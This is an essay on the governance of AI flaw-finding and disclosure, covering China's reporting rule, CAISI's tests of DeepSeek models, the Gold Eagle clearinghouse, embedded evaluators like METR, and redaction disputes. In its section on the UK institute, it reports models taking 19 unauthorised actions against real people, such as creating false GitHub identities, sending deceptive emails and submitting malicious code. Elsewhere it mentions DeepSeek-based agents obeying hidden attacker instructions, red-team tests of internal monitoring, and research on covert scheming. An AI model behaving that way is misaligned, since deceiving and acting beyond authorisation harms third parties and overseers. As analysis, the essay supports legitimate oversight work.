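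Both studies also leave out theft, which is how EternalBlue leaked, and were done before AI models could search for flaws. Fasano and colleagues report that members of Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. With tools like that in use, rediscovery is probably much more common than in 2017, which weakens the case for keeping flaws secret.

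### China's 48-hour rule

American agencies decide only what to do about flaws they already know of, and private finders in the United States have no general duty to report flaws to them. In China, regulations in force since September 2021 require any company doing business there to report software flaws in its products, or in products it uses, to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering them.

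According to Cary and Del Rosso (2023) in *Sleight of hand*, the industry ministry then passes the reports to the police ministry and to a national emergency response centre. That centre shares reports with partners that include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. All of this can happen before the maker has a patch.

The rules also bar finders from publishing code that shows how to exploit a flaw, from exaggerating its severity and, usually, from describing it before a patch exists. The ban on exaggeration might have covered the wilder claims that short sellers made about St. Jude Medical and AMD. But finders have to trust the government to judge what counts as exaggeration, and the government has its own use for severe flaws.

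The clearest evidence of an effect comes from a public Chinese database of flaws in industrial control systems, the equipment that runs factories and power plants. It listed a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020, and ten in 2022. A delay while companies prepared patches could explain part of the drop, but those flaws should have appeared once the patches came out. Cary and Del Rosso infer that makers of these systems were not receiving the reports. One foreign company that obeyed the rule told the ministry about its own flaws, got no reports in return, and heard much less from Chinese researchers than before.

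It is harder to show that state hackers use the flaws reported under the rule. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state groups were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the rule. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) treated that as nearly confirming earlier fears. Cary and Del Rosso are more cautious because Microsoft had less than a year of data.

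China's earlier behaviour makes the suspicion reasonable. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that a database run by the Ministry of State Security had delayed publishing severe flaws, probably so that state hackers could use them first. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) concluded that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the government. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that leaked chats from the Chinese security firm i-Soon suggest a domestic hacking contest supplied flaws to the police ministry. By 2023 the Ministry of State Security had 151 partner companies, whose membership terms required them to supply a combined total of at least 1,955 flaws a year.

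Most of this evidence comes from American companies and institutions, and the commission exists to advise Congress about a rival. The database figures are the easiest part to check. Cary and Del Rosso also acknowledge that the reporting system could help Chinese security companies detect attacks before a patch is ready.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The US government's main public finder of AI flaws is CAISI, a testing centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

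According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre evaluates American and "adversary" systems, looks for backdoors in foreign ones, and helps American companies with testing. It also represents US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and works for American dominance of international standards. With these duties, the centre gains when foreign models do badly, however scrupulous its scientists are.

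In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely to obey an attacker's hidden instructions, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

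Bias in the choice of tests could hardly produce a gap that large. DeepSeek also publishes its weights, so anyone who doubts the jailbreak result can download the model and try to jailbreak it. Lutnick's summary went well beyond what the tests showed. He said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, but CAISI had tested only one foreign company's models. The comparison would not have helped a buyer choose between an American and a French model.

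NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) covered a later model, explained its methods in more detail and came without a comment from Lutnick. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures had put it level with American models only two months old.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school exams that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. It treats a model as a student with ability θ and a task as a question with difficulty δ, and calculates the chance of success as

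p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then converts ability into points, with every 200 extra points tripling the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. These scores imply that on a task V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 succeeds about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

| Test | Availability | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
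|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | CAISI's selection from a university platform | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Built by CAISI, unpublished | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

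V4 nearly matches Opus 4.6 on the public science test and beats it in mathematics. It falls well behind on the last three tests, two of which CAISI developed itself. CAISI weights five subject areas equally, and if the same weights apply to the nine benchmarks it lists, these three make up half the total. Developers can train a model on public questions, which is a good reason to use private tests, but outsiders can't rerun the private ones. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score from only a sample of the challenges.

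CAISI took precautions against favouring American models. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, which doesn't help American developers. The eight-month figure is credible as an estimate, though a different choice of tests could change it by months.

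The choice of which models to examine in public is more open to criticism. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and CAISI later assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The DeepSeek reports include American models mainly as the standard of comparison. Someone who read only these reports would learn a lot about weaknesses in Chinese models but very little about those in American ones.

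### A tester inside the department that gave the order

The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and later lifted them. In between, CAISI tested Anthropic's repairs, so the department that imposed the controls also judged whether Anthropic had satisfied it.

The public has heard about those tests only from the two sides of the dispute. An official said that CAISI had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate, while Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both statements could be true, because safeguards can be strong overall and still fail to stop one technique. But if the department's own testers thought that highly of the original safeguards, Lutnick's order is harder to defend. CAISI could settle the question by publishing its results, as it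 did for DeepSeek V4, but that would risk embarrassing its own secretary.

CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited by Reuters (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, before the Fable 5 dispute began.

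A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems. Testers who work close to decision-makers can quickly correct a misreading like the one Moussouris suspected in June. Those testers will also have a harder time publishing a finding that contradicts a decision their new bosses have made.

According to NIST, CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, to support evaluations of AI during procurement. The same organisation may therefore advise on what the government buys, publish comparisons that influence private buyers, and supply evidence for restrictions. Anthropic has promised to lend government testers technical staff and a "significant" amount of computing power. That should improve the tests, but it also makes the government more dependent on a company it may have to restrict.

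### Gold Eagle and the missing place for jailbreaks

In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump told the Treasury secretary to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The secretary was to consult the national cyber director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to the text quoted in Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*. Companies take part voluntarily. The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle.

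The clearinghouse sits in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The lawyers' guide *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as joint managers. Scott Bessent, who took the call about Fable 5 from Amazon's chief executive, leads the Treasury.

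The Gold Eagle clearinghouse receives reports of software flaws, including those that AI models find. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) says the order tasks the clearinghouse with stopping organisations from duplicating each other's scans, confirming that flaws are real, and deciding which patches should come first. In June, Axios expected it to also sort reports of jailbreaks and other threats to AI models. But the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) refers only to vulnerabilities in software, networks and infrastructure.

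Anthropic has promised to join the clearinghouse and, separately, to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks. A company in Amazon's position today would still have no obvious federal office to report a jailbreak to, and might again call whichever official it knew best.

Gold Eagle raises a milder version of the worry about China's rule. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, helps run it, and companies are handing over unpatched flaws. In its announcement, the White House did not promise that intelligence agencies won't use a reported flaw before the patch is out. The agencies may not plan to do so, and a company that distrusts them can decline to take part. But if the government means to use the reports only for defence, it would lose little by making that a clear public rule.

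It is also unclear how the government treats flaws it finds in AI models. A reliable way to hijack another country's AI agents would be as valuable to a spy as a flaw in Windows, since those agents read email and hold passwords. Public accounts of the equities process deal with software, and none explains whether an agency would have to submit such a technique for review.

### The rules nobody can read

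The same executive order led to a system for reviewing models before release. On 4 August 2026 the White House presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, which agreed to take part voluntarily. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the administration doesn't plan to publish the system, so the account below relies on people familiar with the briefing and on press reports.

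A developer can give the government a model for review for up to 30 days before launch. The review covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks, but one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using tests that may be classified. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees have limited access to it.

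Early review could prevent another Fable 5, because officials would raise their objections before customers came to depend on the model. Secrecy about how to build weapons or break into systems is easy to justify, but secrecy about the thresholds is harder to defend. If outsiders don't know which models qualify or what counts as a failure, they can't tell whether officials have treated a company they are quarrelling with more harshly than one they like. The administration was in open conflict with Anthropic only weeks before it drew up these rules.

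The system appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. Smaller American developers disagree about whether this helps them. They avoid a review, but customers may prefer models with the government's apparent approval. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the work publicly. Organisations from the left and the right have also asked the administration to publish the framework, as Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported.

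### The UK institute investigates its own test

Britain's AISI needs developers' cooperation to test a model before release. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, and people in Britain worried that only the US government would review leading models. Semafor's report gave no reason for the refusal. On the same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to another institute, which had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, so it was still open to some outside scrutiny.

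The refusal came about a month after AISI had published embarrassing news about one of Anthropic's models. In July the institute tested how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out cyberattacks, giving them internet access and switching off important safety classifiers. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created false identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, tried to manipulate the maintainers of real projects, and sent deceptive emails. Mythos 5 also submitted malicious code to one of those projects. The institute says nobody was harmed.

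No public evidence shows that this episode led to the refusal. Anthropic may have thought one government review was enough, or may have wanted to launch sooner. But a tester that needs a developer's permission has to consider how the developer received its last report, whether or not the developer holds a grudge.

AISI then investigated an incident that its own decisions had helped cause. The blame would fall mostly on Anthropic and OpenAI if the explanation stressed the models' behaviour, and on the institute if it stressed the open internet connection. AISI disclosed both settings and said it was building new network controls and live monitoring. Its October 2026 follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, concentrated on the models. When researchers replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked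 just as often.

Anthropic had the opposite interest, since it stood to gain by blaming the test, but in its own assessment it still called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". GitHub confirmed that the activity had broken its rules. The misconduct is therefore well established, but to judge whether a careful tester should have foreseen it, the public relies mostly on AISI's account of its own precautions. Private testers have made similar mistakes. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems after the security firm Irregular set up a test wrongly.

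### How much a state finder is worth

Governments have knowledge that companies lack. The NSA sees which methods foreign hackers use, so it can judge better than most developers how much a jailbreak would add to those methods. CAISI can draw on classified work by other agencies. AISI has repeatedly jailbroken leading models, which shows that a state institute can do first-rate technical work. None of these organisations profits from movements in a developer's share price.

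Owning no shares in AI companies gives governments only a limited advantage, because their other interests are harder to see. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is in a public filing, so a reader can estimate what a flaw would cost Amazon. A government will keep a plan to exploit a flaw secret, and officials will deny wanting to punish a company. A government can also act on its own finding before anyone else has checked it, as happened to Anthropic, while an investor or a rival has to persuade somebody first.

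How much confidence a finding deserves depends largely on whether outsiders can repeat the test. CAISI's political superiors wanted DeepSeek to look bad, but the model's weights are public and CAISI's central security finding is easy to check. Fable 5 is a closed model, the report on it is unpublished, and only the participants have described the test results. The DeepSeek finding therefore deserves far more confidence, even though both findings suited the government's interests equally well.

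A government finder is also more believable when it has no power over the developer and no use for the flaw. AISI comes closer to this than an American agency whose department can take a model off the market. But because AISI has little power over developers, Anthropic was able to turn it away in September, and a finder that needs a developer's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

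## Evaluators whom the developer chooses, pays or admits

When a developer refuses AISI access, the institute keeps its public budget and can still test whatever the developer has released. A private evaluator that works on unreleased models depends more on the developer, which decides whether the evaluator gets access, what it sees, sometimes whether it is paid, and often what it may publish. This is true even if the evaluator owns no shares in the developer and sells nothing that competes with it.

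The choice of evaluator can bias a result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose three evaluators assess the same ten borderline behaviours, and one would sincerely judge two of them dangerous, another five and the third eight. A developer that has read their earlier reports can pick the most lenient evaluator. Researchers have measured effects of this kind in experiments on auditors in other industries.

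A developer that controls access can influence evaluators who hope to be invited back. Suppose an evaluator values future access at 100 (the numbers are invented) and expects a harsh report to cut its chance of being invited back from 90% to 60%. The expected loss is 30, so if the harsh report would improve its reputation by only 20, the evaluator has an incentive to soften it. Limited access also restricts which flaws evaluators can find, since they can't report a flaw in a training run they never saw.

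A developer that pays an evaluator can also withdraw the fee. A redaction right contractually allows a developer to remove material from an evaluator's published report. The developer uses this right after the evaluator has reached its conclusions, and it limits what others can check, much as the confidentiality terms of many bug bounties do.

METR, a Californian non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, has been unusually candid about these pressures. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that any of the companies could have withdrawn partway through without the public learning of it. METR contested few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible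 nor very relevant. Leaving out weak claims is good editing, but METR doesn't mention leaving out any that were flattering. It stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the report.

### OpenAI's money and the FrontierMath benchmark

The best-known dispute over payment concerned FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. The research organisation Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch credited OpenAI in a revised version of its paper the same day.

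In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch wrote on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them.

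No one has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. The secrecy still did harm, because mathematicians who might have refused to work for OpenAI were not given the chance, and readers of the o3 announcement could not know that the company had paid for the exam and had the answers.

Epoch then explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025) that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and would have the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back to test for cheating. In April 2025 Epoch ran the released version of o3 itself and got about 10%. This was well below OpenAI's 25%, but OpenAI had used an earlier version of the model with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed.

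For a later, harder tier of 48 problems, Epoch withheld 20 from OpenAI. In January 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of those 20 and 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had. Training on those 28 should have produced the opposite pattern. The numbers are small and the withheld problems may have been easier, but this is much better evidence than a verbal promise and doesn't require anyone to trust either party.

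### Who pays METR and the others

METR is funded mainly by donations and does not accept money from AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AISI. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR's *Updates* report about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, so a single developer's fee could not easily sway it.

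METR makes significant use of free access to developers' models, for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. It could use its $71 million to buy access to public models, but it could not get access to unreleased ones unless the developer agreed.

METR cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. METR's summary of this rule doesn't mention investors. METR lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support, and the fund's main donor is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Tallinn was funding work on AI risk long before Anthropic existed, and nothing suggests he has tried to influence METR. But a rule meant to keep out developers' money should probably cover shareholders, who have more at stake in a finding than most employees do.

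An evaluator's staff can also have personal ties to developers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its people have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. That may be right, but a rule as strict as the accountants' might leave nobody to do the work, because few people can assess a frontier training run and most of them know one another.

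METR's record is the best evidence against Gyges's charge that it isn't meaningfully independent. METR (2026) concluded in May that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the company's use of a small staff survey as evidence. METR has also attacked developers' defences from the inside. One of its employees spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities, and METR published accounts of both.

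OpenAI's other assessors have different interests. Apollo Research began in 2023 with philanthropic grants, and Transluce is a non-profit lab. Goodfire is a company that sells a platform for analysing the inside of AI models. The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down (relayed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in 2025, so OpenAI may have admitted an assessor that its main competitor partly owns. It isn't obvious which way having OpenAI as a possible buyer and Anthropic as an investor would push Goodfire's findings.

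### What the developers promised, and the terms they offered

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluation, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same kind of access on 12 September. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

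In private negotiations, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). They feared that embedded staff might take trade secrets to a competitor. The parties discussed having the developer's employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

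Either measure would make evaluations less informative. Engineers speak less freely about their employer's mistakes when a colleague is present. And an evaluator who can see only one developer's model will find it harder to tell a flaw in that model from one shared by all developers' models. Nobody could make that distinction on the first day of the Fable 5 affair.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices, and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR is allowed to publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, but it decides what belongs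 in those categories.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says an evaluator should have expertise, hold no equity in the company it evaluates, and not depend on that company financially or operationally. METR meets the conditions on equity and money, but its operational independence is debatable because its most valuable work needs Anthropic's permission. Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. In December 2025 Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic in which it would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude and would sell services built on it. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but bad news about Claude would hurt that business.

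Anthropic has compared its arrangement to resident bank examiners. Gyges objects that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and on this point the criticism is hard to answer, because a bank can't dismiss its examiner. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. That support might supply some of the missing authority.

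OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. It gives each of them access to whatever it considers necessary for a particular assessment:

- Apollo has a team of six for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, whether tests or internal use have revealed such behaviour, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
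- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. The two have also agreed provisionally on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Goodfire will put researchers inside OpenAI to monitor and debug training. Its main readers will be OpenAI's own staff, though it will publish some of what it learns.

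Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought these terms fell short of Altman's pledge. He seems to be right, because an evaluator with access like an employee's can look into parts of the company that nobody planned to show it, whereas OpenAI's assessors start from a list. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and didn't mention what Altman had said in September. It called the agreements a first phase, so the access may grow.

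| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what fits them | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator may disclose about redactions | That they happened, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect the conclusions and a reader's ability to assess them |

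Apollo also agreed not to publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from the publication of unverified remarks, and Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to attest. But some flaws first come to light when an engineer mentions them in conversation, and to publish those, Apollo would need either OpenAI's approval or a second source that OpenAI probably controls.

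### The dismissals at OpenAI

That restriction came five weeks after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company announced the firings on 9 October, citing a "breach of trust", and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides.

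The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

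OpenAI has not published its investigation, so outsiders can't tell what information was involved or whether sharing it could have done harm. The known facts are consistent with an employee disclosing too much, even if their work included briefing an evaluator, or with the company applying a confidentiality rule more strictly to people whose opinions it dislikes.

Whichever account is true, OpenAI engineers who have read about Korbak will be more cautious when answering METR's questions. OpenAI could reduce that caution by stating exactly what employees may tell an embedded evaluator without asking anyone first. If its own account is accurate, it has a reason to do so, because clear rules would also prevent further breaches.

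### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest example of redaction so far is in METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That speed matters because a developer whose models improve faster has less time to catch dangerous behaviour in each one. METR wasn't looking for a jailbreak, but the limits on what it could publish would have worked the same way for a flaw.

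Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, starting on 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and received an offer, but declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

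Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and disclose that redactions had occurred. It also published a table of the important evidence it was and wasn't able to discuss. The withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR warned that some redactions were hard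 to describe without revealing what they covered.

A right to redact anything non-public is broader than the terms Anthropic described in October, which limited redaction to categories set in advance. METR had begun this work two months before that announcement, so later reports may be less heavily redacted. Yet a broad right doesn't always lead to heavy redaction. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, and Anthropic removed nothing. The reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. The METR team that worked between August and October saw far more but also had far more redacted before publication, so deeper access alone does not give the public deeper evidence.

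Anthropic also influenced what METR examined. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. In September, Amodei had presented embedded evaluation as part of a push to "redouble efforts" on safety, and the division of computing power is one of the few figures that could show whether the push was real. METR disclosed the cancelled check, which it could not have done under a contract that kept the planned scope secret.

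Even with these limits, METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said AI was speeding up research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate, but readers would have inferred a smaller speedup from it.

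### Weighing a conclusion without its evidence

Part of METR's conclusion holds up without the hidden evidence. METR's published analysis found that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The published analysis is therefore enough to make some acceleration likely, with a wide range close to the one METR settled on. The claim that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration deserves less confidence, because it depends much more on material that outsiders can't see and is, by METR's own account, a guess.

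For the parts that rest on trust, it matters whether the developer would have liked the answer. Suppose a sincere evaluator who has seen everything gets a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time. A reader who began at even odds should then be 80% confident in its answer. Now add a 30% chance that the evaluator has become so dependent that it will give whichever answer the developer prefers. If the answer is the one the developer wanted, the reader's confidence should be

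(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) / [(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2)] = 0.86 / 1.30 ≈ 66%

If the answer is unwelcome to the developer, confidence stays at 80%, because a captured evaluator would never have given it. The percentages are invented, but confidence differs between the two cases whenever there is any chance of capture.

It is hard to say which case the twofold estimate belongs to. Rapid progress supports Amodei's public argument that the industry should slow down, and it probably appealed to investors two weeks before Anthropic listed its shares. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But faster progress also invites closer regulation. Readers should probably discount the estimate somewhat.

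In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed their early warning threshold. METR had little to gain from Anthropic by publishing the second finding, so readers can discount it less. METR also went against its own interest by complaining about the redactions, and it acknowledged that criticising them could affect its future access to companies.

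None of this protects against an honest mistake. If METR misread an internal measure, nobody outside could point it out, except perhaps a second evaluator admitted on the same terms. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, sees a more basic problem. An accountant's signature is useful because accounting has settled standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She argues that the field can't develop any while it relies on opaque judgement.

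### How far the reasons for redaction hold

Developers say they redact material mainly because it could help people misuse a model or help competitors. The misuse argument is strong for a jailbreak that the developer has not yet fixed. It justifies redacting the prompt, but much less often the flaw's existence or severity.

Anthropic gave only the competitive reason in November. According to METR, the company wanted to withhold confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. Brinsa reports that McCandlish conceded the cuts made METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them because the details had commercial value and might teach other laboratories to work faster. There is a safety argument for withholding such details, since helping everyone speed up would make a race more dangerous. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and in a close case an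 outsider can't tell which purpose led the company to cut a detail.

The argument seems stronger for some of the withheld items than for others. A competitor could use details of bottlenecks to decide where to put its engineers. It would learn from an estimate of how fast algorithms are improving that progress is possible, but not how to achieve it, and a rounded figure or a range would reveal even less. Reuters' sources pointed out that, to judge a model's risk, outsiders may need information that a laboratory considers crucial intellectual property, so some real conflicts will remain even if everyone is reasonable.

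An earlier case shows that a developer can protect secrets while leaving readers much better informed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged Anthropic's redactions to its own report by their scope, the stated reasons, the balance with the public interest, and whether they affected any disagreement. It found them small and justified, and Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred. Only two mattered to METR's view: an estimate of how far Anthropic had scaled up the computing behind Claude Opus 4, and some details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise this material. Anthropic withheld the content, which METR thought appropriate, but told readers in its public report that METR had received it. Likewise, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had cut from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, mainly details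 of a checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions.

The fear of leaks is reasonable too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and tried to reach internal data through an exposed part of its systems in May. It believes they got nothing sensitive. METR (2026) explained in February that it limits the most sensitive information to the researchers directly involved, who refer to it by codename. The risk of a leak is a reason to control what evaluators can copy and take off site, but it doesn't justify editing a finished report, because it has no bearing on whether a sentence in that report is safe to publish.

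## How software disclosure rules compare with the channels for AI flaws

METR could negotiate with Anthropic over what it would see and publish, but a finder without METR's standing usually has to accept whatever reporting channel the developer offers, if there is one. AI developers borrowed much of the design of these channels from software security, where finders and companies have argued for decades about who may publish a flaw and when. Software companies rarely ask finders about their motives, and mostly they haven't needed to. Whether AI developers can also ignore motives depends on why this worked for software.

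### From report to advisory

The model for a coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. It dates from 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled a large part of the early internet. The centre also publishes a handbook on coordinated disclosure, *The CERT Guide to CVD*. The usual process has six steps:

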